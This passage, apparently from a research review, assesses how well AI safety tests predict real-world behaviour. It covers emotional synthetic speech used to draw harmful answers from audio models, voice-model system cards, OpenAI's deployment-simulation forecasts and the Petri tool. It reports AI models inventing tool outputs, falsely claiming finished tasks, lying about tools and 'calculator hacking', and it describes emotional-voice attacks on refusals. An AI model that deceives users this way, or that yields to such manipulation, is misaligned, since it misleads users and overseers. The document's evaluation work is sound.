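The 1,000 typed questions show how natural inputs can become staged when researchers turn them into a test set. The researchers dropped questions of 50 words or more, kept only those that two language models rated as fairly common and difficult, and then reviewed those by hand. The users might also have phrased their questions differently aloud.

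None of the paired comparisons of recognizers or assistants focused on angry or frightened voices. Li, Chen and colleagues caution that the small differences they found may not hold where emotion in the voice matters. The human speech in these comparisons was often staged too. Lau's speakers read books, Tuncer's read prompts, and those in the sycophancy check read math problems. Even where synthetic speech gave the same results as people reading aloud, it might not give the same results as an upset customer.

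### From fixed recordings to live conversations

A perfectly realistic voice does not make up for the wrong test questions. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), 484 paid participants spoke to six systems about whatever they would expect a voice assistant to handle. Each time, they saw written answers from two unnamed systems and picked the better one, which gave about 7,500 votes. The researchers then checked whether 20 existing benchmarks, made of fixed recordings, could have predicted the votes.

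The benchmarks mostly failed to predict which systems users preferred. Even the best benchmark ranked only about two thirds of the pairs of systems in the same order as users did, where guessing would get half. Together, the benchmarks explained 30% of the variation in preferences. GPT-4o came first on more of the benchmark tasks than any other system, but users preferred a simple combination of a speech recognizer and the text model Llama 3. For text chatbots, by contrast, Li, Held and colleagues cite correlations above 0.8 between popular benchmarks and live preferences.

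The choice of tasks is a better explanation than synthetic voices. Synthetic voices can't be the main explanation, because many of the benchmarks used human recordings, including those of IEMOCAP's actors and of volunteers reading sentences. Several benchmarks tested whether a model could detect sarcasm, accent or emotion. But in a sample of 100 live recordings, half were factual questions, such as what a galaxy is, and most of the rest asked for advice, small talk or a simple task. When users explained their votes, they most often mentioned how detailed the answer was. In the terms used for the bank, this is mainly a selection error, made worse by scoring something other than what users cared about.

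The comparison has limits for safety testing. With only six systems, a few close votes could change the ranking, and a preferred answer isn't necessarily a safe one. The participants were paid to try out an assistant, and none was calling about an urgent problem such as missing rent, so their votes might not reveal an assistant that fails only with desperate customers.

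## What do safety tests with synthetic emotional speech show?

An audio-language model that refuses a harmful request in a calm voice might comply when the voice is angry. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested ten models for this with 8,320 clips of synthetic speech. They worried that people who want harmful help might use an emotional voice to get it, and that upset users who mean no harm might trigger unsafe answers. Every request in the test is malicious, so the results bear mainly on the first worry.

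### One request in sixteen voices

The requests are the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, which Kaur found to be unlike ordinary use. A speech program, CosyVoice 2, produced 16 spoken versions of each request, one in a neutral voice and the rest in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness) at low, medium and high intensity. It produced each emotion by copying the voice in a short reference recording.

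The reference recordings came from CREMA-D, a collection of 7,442 clips in which 91 actors say 12 fixed sentences with different emotions and intensities. The actors' emotions are often hard to hear. According to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, a panel of 2,443 people recognized the intended emotion from the voice alone 40.9% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among six emotions.

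Feng and colleagues therefore had at least three annotators check every synthetic clip. If the annotators didn't all agree on a clip's emotion and intensity, the program regenerated it until they did. Annotators qualified by matching the official labels on at least 95% of a trial set from CREMA-D. That is so far above 40.9% that either the trial clips must have been unusually clear or the annotators must have been unusually good.

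Each model then answered every clip once, always choosing its most likely next word so that the wording didn't vary by chance. GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information, and the unsafe rate is the share of answers that did both. The words and the speaker were the same in all 16 versions, so any difference in a model's unsafe rate beyond chance must come from the sound of the voice, a conclusion that few tests of natural speech could support.

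### How much did the voice matter?

The table gives unsafe rates in percent for the emotion (other than neutral) that was least safe for each model.

| Model | Emotion | Neutral voice | Emotional voice, all levels | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Sad | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | Fearful | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sad | 1.54 | 2.76 | 2.31 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
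| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Disgusted | 1.73 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.27 | 3.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Disgusted | 3.08 | 4.81 | 3.27 | 6.15 | 5.00 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Angry | 3.27 | 8.01 | 3.46 | 3.65 | 16.92 |
| SpeechGPT | Sad | 17.50 | 16.35 | 15.58 | 17.69 | 15.77 |
| SALMONN 7B | Happy | 34.23 | 32.18 | 34.62 | 29.04 | 32.88 |
| Typhoon-audio | Angry | 64.04 | 71.79 | 70.96 | 74.23 | 70.19 |
| SALMONN 13B | Disgusted | 72.88 | 81.03 | 88.08 | 72.31 | 82.69 |

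Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. The standard error measures how far a gap would typically move if the researchers repeated the test with other requests and clips of the same sort. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ clips, it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Each model heard 520 neutral clips and 1,560 in each emotion. For MiniCPM-o the standard error is 1.04 points, so the gap of 4.74 points between neutral and angry is about 4.6 standard errors, far too large to be luck. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the gap between neutral and disgusted is 1.73 points, or about 1.9 standard errors. That would be borderline for a single comparison, and it is weaker than that here because disgust was the worst of five emotions. The largest of five gaps will often look impressive even if the voice makes no difference. (The formula is also only approximate, because it ignores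 the fact that all the versions share the same 520 requests.)

By the same calculation, SALMONN 13B and Typhoon-audio gave unsafe answers more often to an emotional voice than to a neutral one, by more than three standard errors. For the other models, any increase was at most about two standard errors. SpeechGPT and SALMONN 7B gave more unsafe answers to the neutral voice than to any emotional one. SALMONN 7B's unsafe rate was 34.23% for neutral clips and 22.31% for angry ones, a difference of about five standard errors.

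Feng and colleagues found that 91% of SALMONN 7B's answers to angry clips contained no stock refusal such as "I cannot do this", yet most of its answers were harmless. The model may have misheard the requests or just answered badly, so the harmless answers don't show that anger makes it careful. MiniCPM-o showed a milder version of this pattern. With an angry voice, its answers without a refusal rose by 18.5 points, but its harmful answers rose by only 4.7.

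The voice therefore changed the behavior of several models, but no single emotion was the most dangerous for all of them. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested for the opposite error, refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, and also found no consistent pattern. Gemini 2.5 wrongly refused 65.8% of such requests in a neutral voice and 67.3% in a fearful one, while Qwen3-Omni's rate fell from 49.8% to 45.5%. A tester who finds that anger weakens one model's refusals therefore can't assume that it will weaken another's.

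The emotion in the voice hardly affected which models looked safest. Ranking the ten models by their unsafe rates on angry clips instead of neutral ones swaps only two neighboring pairs. Unsafe rates ranged from under 1% to over 70% across the models, a much larger difference than any effect of emotion. A buyer choosing among these ten would have done nearly as well with a test in one neutral voice.

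### Is moderate emotion the most dangerous?

Feng and colleagues report that most of the models were least safe at medium emotional intensity, and suggest that models may be more vulnerable to subtle, naturalistic emotion than to exaggerated emotion. If so, tests with strongly acted recordings would understate the risk with ordinary callers, whose emotions are mostly mild.

The results are only weak evidence that medium emotional intensity leads to the highest unsafe rate. The rate was highest at medium intensity for five of the ten models, at low intensity for two, and at high intensity for two. Qwen2.5-Omni had the same rate at all three. If intensity made no difference, medium would still have the highest rate for at least five of the nine untied models about one time in seven.

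The five models that were least safe at medium intensity also show only small differences, with medium at most about 1.2 standard errors above the next level. DeSTA2.5-Audio, for example, gave 7 unsafe answers out of 520 at medium intensity and 6 at low. The large effects of intensity are in models that don't fit the claim. SALMONN 13B was much less safe at low intensity than at medium, and MiniCPM-o was much less safe at high intensity than at low or medium.

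In MiniCPM-o, almost all of the effect of anger came from the most intense clips. Out of 520 clips at each level, the model gave harmful answers to 17 neutral clips, 18 mildly angry ones, 19 moderately angry ones and 88 very angry ones. The average rate across the three anger levels, 8.01%, is more than double the rate for mild or moderate anger and less than half the rate for the very angry clips.

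### What would carry over to real callers?

That average gives equal weight to mild, moderate and intense anger. In real speech intense emotion is much rarer than that, as the pooled recordings of spontaneous speech suggested. Suppose that 80% of angry speakers are mildly angry, 17% moderately and 3% intensely. The mix is invented, but the calculation works the same way for a measured one:

0.80 × 3.46% + 0.17 × 3.65% + 0.03 × 16.92% = 3.9%

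This is less than half of the 8.0% that equal weights give, and only 0.6 points above the rate for a neutral voice, a gap well within sampling error. So the test's clearest finding about anger nearly disappears under a plausible mix of callers.

MiniCPM-o's rates for mild and moderate anger are almost equal, so its unsafe rate for angry speech depends almost entirely on the share of intense anger. Each extra percentage point of intense anger adds about 0.13 points to the unsafe rate. On a complaints line where 20% of the angry callers were intensely angry, the rate would be about 6.2%. A low average doesn't mean the intense cases are safe, since the model gave harmful answers to about one in six of those clips.

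Reweighting doesn't make the clips more realistic. The program copied actors, and very intense reference clips may have led it to produce distorted sound. The annotators rejected clips with noticeable artifacts, but a model may react to artifacts that people don't notice. Feng and colleagues don't report checking for false alarms by having people speak the failed requests.

The rule of unanimous agreement also makes the clips less realistic. When listeners judged spontaneous clips of low intensity for Juslin and colleagues, the most popular emotion got 46% of the answers on average. At that level of agreement, three listeners would all pick it for only about one clip in ten (0.46³), or somewhat more, because some clips are clearer than others. Most clips of real mild emotion would therefore have failed the check. The 3.46% is MiniCPM-o's rate for mild anger that everybody can hear. Its rate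 for anger that half of the listeners would miss is unknown, though I would guess it is close to the neutral rate.

The most serious mismatch between the test and real calls is in what the speaker says. AdvBench's requests are complete, tidy instructions of about 12 words, written to be clearly harmful. The customer whose rent has gone to the wrong account wants their money back, and no request in the test resembles that. The danger in that call is that the assistant skips the identity check or says something rash to calm the caller down. The 3.9% is an estimate for harmful requests in an angry voice, so it can't be used as the share of angry calls that go wrong.

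The effect of a voice's sound on whether a model refuses probably carries over to human speech. Several models responded differently to the same words depending on how the voice sounded, in one case by a wide margin, and it would be odd if human voices never had this effect. But the size of the effect, and the emotion that causes it, may well differ with real speakers.

### How laboratories test their voice models

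Companies that release voice models also rely heavily on synthetic speech. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), describes tests in which OpenAI's own speech program read existing written safety tests aloud to the model. OpenAI then scored transcripts of the model's spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with written requests and 93% with spoken ones. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time when they were written and 82% when they were spoken. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned from text carried over to speech.

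The company warned that synthetic inputs might not represent what users send, and that intonation, valence (how positive or negative a voice sounds), background noise and people talking over each other could change the model's behavior. It did test different accents and speakers, using voice samples from 27 English speakers from many countries, and found no difference in refusals, but it did not vary the emotion.

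OpenAI also had more than 100 outside red-teamers test the model, and the last group used the phone app intended for customers. There was anecdotal evidence that the model became less safe when the audio was poor or noisy, or when someone interrupted it. Tests with a clean synthetic voice reading one request at a time would have missed these problems.

By July 2026 OpenAI had added recordings of real users to its safety tests. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) uses two sets of prompts to compare new voice models with the ones they replaced. One set comes from users who agreed to share their voice conversations. OpenAI made the other by generating text from its safety policies and converting it to speech. The results below are for the larger of the two new models in the six categories that both sets cover. Higher scores are safer.

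| Category | Real users, old model | Real users, new model | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

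The new model improved in every category on the synthetic prompts, by 22 points on average. On the real prompts it improved by an average of 4 points, partly because the old model already did well on them and had less room to improve. In the emotional reliance category, which covers the risk that a user comes to lean on the model for emotional support, the new model did 19 points better on synthetic prompts but 6 points worse on real ones. OpenAI notes that the drop isn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but the real prompts still don't show the large improvement seen on the synthetic ones.

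This is more worrying because of how OpenAI chose the real prompts. It built the set around cases where its old models weren't yet giving ideal answers, which should make any replacement look better by comparison, since a new model may fail on different cases. The new model still didn't improve on emotional reliance or mental health.

The synthetic test did best on illicit behavior, where both sets showed large gains. That makes sense if a request for illegal help is easy to recognize from a sentence or two, whoever makes it. Reliance on a chatbot is more likely to show over a long conversation. OpenAI similarly explains that the real prompts more often had ambiguous context, longer histories and users who kept pushing, and it cautions that good results on the synthetic set "may not translate to production behavior". It also warns that neither set measures how often failures happen in use,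 because it chose difficult prompts for both.

This is the closest any of these laboratories has come to comparing staged and natural voice inputs on the same models, but it doesn't test emotional speech, because OpenAI didn't choose the recordings for emotion. OpenAI says it transcribes the audio and then generates the model's response, so it's unclear whether the model receives the audio or only the transcript. If it receives only the transcript, an angry tone couldn't have affected the scores.

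Other laboratories have published less. For *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), five human testers, each acting a role, held 50 conversations with the model and adapted their approach to its replies. The model behaved safely in 46 conversations (92%), compared with 48 (96%) for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, a difference too small to show which model is safer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which covers translation and transcription models, lists the types of safety evaluation the company ran but gives no results.

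### The missing test with real emotion

No published safety test seems to play a voice model recordings of people who were really angry, frightened or grieving and then score its answers for harm. Academic tests mostly use synthetic speech, often for good reasons. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) used a single neutral voice for every prompt so that tone couldn't affect the results. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) covers cases where the voice *should* change the answer, such as when the speaker sounds like a child, but its speech is also mostly synthetic. *ParaBridge* (2026), which trains models to act on such cues, uses audio that is either synthetic or from public speech collections, and its distressing content is simulated.

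Some of these papers acknowledge the problem. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), which tests whether models that grade spoken replies take the voice into account, says that using synthetic speech makes it possible to change only the tone but reduces external validity. The study also tested some human speech. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), human listeners recognized about 97% of the synthetic unsafe dialogues as unsafe. The paper notes that this figure doesn't estimate how common unsafe dialogues are among real users.

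Michael and colleagues used calls from eye patients that contain real frustration, but they tested only whether models could detect it, not what the models would say to the patient. OpenAI scores replies to real recordings but doesn't sort the speakers by emotion. A company with recordings like these could choose the ones in which the user sounds upset and compare the model's replies to them with its replies to the same words in a neutral synthetic voice. If the rate of unsafe replies differed, the user's voice would be a likely cause, but the company would also have to rule out differences in sound quality, for instance by adding the original background noise to the synthetic version.

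## Do selected test prompts predict how often chat models misbehave in use?

OpenAI's voice tests couldn't measure how often its models fail in use, because the company had picked difficult prompts. For text, OpenAI can estimate that rate by taking a random sample of the millions of conversations ChatGPT's users have typed and seeing how a new model would reply. It can then compare the result with what the model does after its release.

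In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested deployment simulation at OpenAI on GPT-5 series models. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a test whose scores OpenAI publishes when it releases a model. Both use prompts from real users, but OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because earlier models had answered them badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company built Challenging Prompts because its models had nearly stopped failing an easier test, and failure rates on the new test don't represent average use.

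### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a language model label each reply according to fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that misbehavior.
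5. After the release, label real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare.

For example, if 20 of 200,000 regenerated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

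The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crimes, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

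The study samples randomly from only part of ChatGPT's traffic, which excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want help with something shameful or illegal may well prefer a temporary chat, so the study could underestimate the real rates for some categories.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before they first looked at the real results. These new forecasts are the main ones for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's announcement calls them "pre-registered" but doesn't mention that the researchers made them after the release.

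### Did it predict which failures would become more common?

Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, all of them harmful content. Three changes of model therefore give 27 chances to predict whether a failure would become more or less common.

| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
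| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation did much better on the large changes, which matter most for deciding whether to release a model. Neither method did much better than a coin toss on the small changes, where the real direction of change may itself be due to chance.

The whole gap between the simulation and Challenging Prompts on large changes comes from two categories, extremism and help with violent crimes. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. None of the four models failed any Challenging Prompt about extremism, so the test predicted no change every time, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10, and the remaining difference comes from help with violent crimes at two releases. The extremism rates depend on very few conversations,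 since 2.0 per 100,000 is about four in a sample of 200,000.

Real users wrote the prompts in both tests, so artificial wording can't explain the difference, and the comparison mainly isolates the effect of selection. It therefore provides no evidence that hand-written or machine-written prompts forecast poorly, although the paper's summary claims an advantage over "traditional evaluations" in general. Williams and colleagues reasonably expected Challenging Prompts to predict at least as well as artificial ones because Challenging Prompts come from real use, but they didn't use any artificial prompts to forecast failure rates.

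Selecting test prompts can reverse the apparent direction of a change in failure rate, even when every prompt is real. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent crimes fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The new model may have improved on ordinary requests and become worse on the hardest ones. A bank that tests assistants on too many furious calls could choose the wrong one for the same reason.

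Choosing prompts by past failures can also make a new model look better than it is, as it could in OpenAI's voice tests. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10 of the same 100,000 conversations, and four of these failures occur in the same conversations. On a test built from the old model's ten failures, the old model fails every time and the new one only 40% of the time.

Scores on Challenging Prompts tended to rise or fall together across categories, but they weren't consistently biased toward new models. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in all eight categories other than extremism, and GPT-5.2 then did better than GPT-5.1 in all eight. At each release, real failure rates rose in some categories and fell in others. The simulation correctly predicted that help with both violent and non-violent crime would become less common with GPT-5.1, while Challenging Prompts did not predict either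 decline. For GPT-5.2, both methods predicted improvement in every category, and both were wrong about sexual content, violence and help with violent crime. Sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies, while the simulation had forecast a fall to 37.8.

### How close were the forecast rates?

A failure rate on Challenging Prompts isn't a forecast of the real rate, so Williams and colleagues had to convert it. For each category they took the scores and real rates of the three earlier models and fitted the line

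log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

They then used that line to convert GPT-5.4's score into an expected real rate. The conversion is fragile because a line with two adjustable numbers easily fits three points. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, taken from Williams and colleagues' published figures for each category. Every numeric column except the first gives rates per 100,000 replies.

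| Category | Failed Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent crime | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
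| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

No single multiplier converts failure rates on the test into failure rates in real use. GPT-5.4 failed about 60 times as often on Challenging Prompts as in real use for sexual content, and about 1,200 times as often for graphic violence. Ranking the problems by failure rate on the test would have put graphic violence second, but it ranked fifth in real use.

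For non-violent crime, selection made the test too *easy*. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts in this category but still failed about 11 times per 100,000 replies in use. A new model's failures may occur on requests that its predecessors handled well, which nobody had a reason to include in the test. Developers may also have worked hardest to fix the failures they had already collected.

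The simulation's forecast was better in six of the nine categories. If the two methods were equally good, luck alone would give the simulation a lead this large about 5% of the time (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results. The forecasts from before the release did better than Challenging Prompts in seven of the nine categories (p = 0.13).

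### Would assuming no change have worked as well?

Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of 100,000 replies and encouraged extremism in about five, and anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have predicted a large gap. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, have a correlation of about 0.87. The median error is roughly 1.5-fold for both.

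The researchers had planned a formal test of this. Each forecast p gets the penalty

−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of misbehaving replies among N real ones. The penalty is smallest when p equals the real rate, K/N. Averaged over the 20 categories, the simulation's penalty was slightly *higher* than that for assuming no change. The p-value was 0.66, which means that two equally good methods would give the simulation a result at least this favorable about two times in three.

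This verdict depends heavily on a few categories, because the penalty gives more weight to common misbehavior. The simulation forecast 127 invented facts per 100,000 replies, while GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was much closer to the real 322. Without invented facts, the simulation beats the assumption of no change. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, probably the change a developer would most have wanted to know about, and the simulation forecast 198.

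The simulation predicted rates better than assuming no change did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This split favors the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly when rates change a lot. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. Still, a developer who assumes no change can never get a warning, so the simulation is useful even if its average error is no smaller.

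### Old conversations or a faulty replay?

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from after its own release. This splits the error into two factors:

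forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

The first factor compares the same model in the same replay environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of using old ones. The second compares that model's replays of new conversations with its real use, so it measures the effect of differences between the replay environment and the real product. For example, suppose the forecast is 10, the replay of new conversations gives 8, and the real rate is 16. Using old conversations raised the forecast by a factor of 1.25, and the replay environment lowered it by a factor of 2. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 1.6.

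The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may give a different result during the replay.

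The old conversations introduce selection error because they contain last season's mix of requests. The environment also makes the test less realistic, even though real people wrote every word. A natural input can therefore become partly staged when testers replay it somewhere else. For example, the bank might play a real customer's call to an assistant that can't look up the customer's account.

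Using the latest conversations should reduce the selection error. In the median category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that weekly variation.

By July 2026 OpenAI was still expanding its use of the method, and for the GPT-5.6 release it simulated only Sol, the flagship of three new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the simulation of Sol with a simulation of the old model, rather than with the old model's real rates. If the replay environment halves both models' failure rates, the ratio between them is still right. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much harmful content overall as the old model, but 40% more disallowed sexual content. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold,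 so the environment seems to have improved. But OpenAI had changed its methods so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they use tools constantly, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its coding agent. They then showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, records of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

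GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real tasks. That is better evidence that the simulation is realistic than its fooling one judge, especially as the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge. OpenAI has since used the method for a newer model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the newer model received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

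### Can outsiders use public chats instead?

A bank launching its first assistant has no earlier conversations to replay, and outside auditors rarely see a company's records. Williams and colleagues therefore tested WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams's team randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply.

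Predictions from WildChat were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for predictions from recent private conversations. That increase in error is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat chats were two or three years old and came from people who knew strangers would read them. In 63.9% of cases, WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for choosing between similar models.

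*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines these results in more detail and adds two more OpenAI models. In this analysis, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The test also detected GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in use, although the prompts came from conversations with models that didn't do this. Old conversations can therefore reveal failures specific to a new model.

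The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. This figure can't be on the same scale as the averages above, because Williams and colleagues report an average error of only 2.5-fold across all the misalignment categories, most of which are among the six. A few forecasts close to zero probably inflated the 37-fold figure. It still makes sense that the forecasts were worse for these six categories, because the sampled WildChat conversations give a model few chances to lie about a long task. About two thirds of them have at most two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

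Outside auditors also can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The synthetic test that agreed

The comparisons so far are all between sets of real prompts. The best evidence for fully staged tests comes from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic. Petri has language models make up whole conversations designed to draw out serious misbehavior, such as deceiving users, helping with misuse or undermining human oversight. These conversations are very different from ordinary use.

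Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of what to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, though some of their names had to be inferred from release dates. The two tests ranked the 11 models almost identically, with 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order and a rank correlation of 0.973 (1 means identical rankings). Moving one model two places and keeping the rest in order would produce exactly these numbers.

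Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high, so both would measure a general tendency to be safe. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up, following instructions badly or refusing the wrong requests. In that case, the agreement would show little about the rare and serious misbehavior that Petri is meant to find. One way to test this would be to rank the models on only Petri's most serious failures and check whether the ranking still agrees with WildChat's.

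Much of the agreement could also come from newer models being better at nearly everything, since alignment scores improved over time in both tests. If so, almost any reasonable test would rank the models similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time would show how much agreement is left.

Petri's agreement with WildChat is also only indirect evidence about real use, because WildChat is a stand-in for it. Within single categories of misbehavior, WildChat's ranking of five OpenAI models had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use. The 11 models in the Petri comparison probably differ more from each other than five successive OpenAI models do, which makes them easier to rank. Nobody has published real failure rates for the other companies' models, so neither test can be checked against real use for them.

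Even so, a buyer choosing among those 11 models would have made nearly the same choice with invented conversations as with real ones. Petri's scores can't be used to predict how often the chosen model will misbehave, but they seem good enough to roughly rank models that are quite different. Synthetic speech likewise ranked speech recognizers well but gave the wrong error rates.

### Can OpenAI grade itself?

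OpenAI built the models, ran the simulation, wrote the grading instructions and owns the private data. No outside group seems to have repeated the forecasts, and none can without that data. The researchers do report several results that count against their method, including that it did not beat a forecast of no change and that two corrections made it look worse.

The automated grader is a bigger worry. It labels replies both before and after the release, so an accurate forecast shows only that the grader's later labels were predictable. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 as graphic violence would be excellent by most standards, but it would produce 10 false cases per 100,000 replies. The measured rate for GPT-5.4 was 13.7 per 100,000, so most of these cases could be mistakes and the forecast would still look good. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on GPT-5.6 that the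 labels may be imprecise, especially for rare misbehavior.

In the Petri comparison, an OpenAI model graded both OpenAI's models and competitors' models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3, an older OpenAI model, and only five of 105 pairs of models swapped order. Both judges come from OpenAI, so they could share a bias. The close match with results from a competitor's test is better evidence that any bias toward OpenAI's models was small.

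### Failures too rare to sample

The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had run it then. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would catch something subtle or rare.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers conclude that any new kind probably occurred in no more than about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000. A misbehavior that common would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the conclusion assumes that the audit catches every new kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times.

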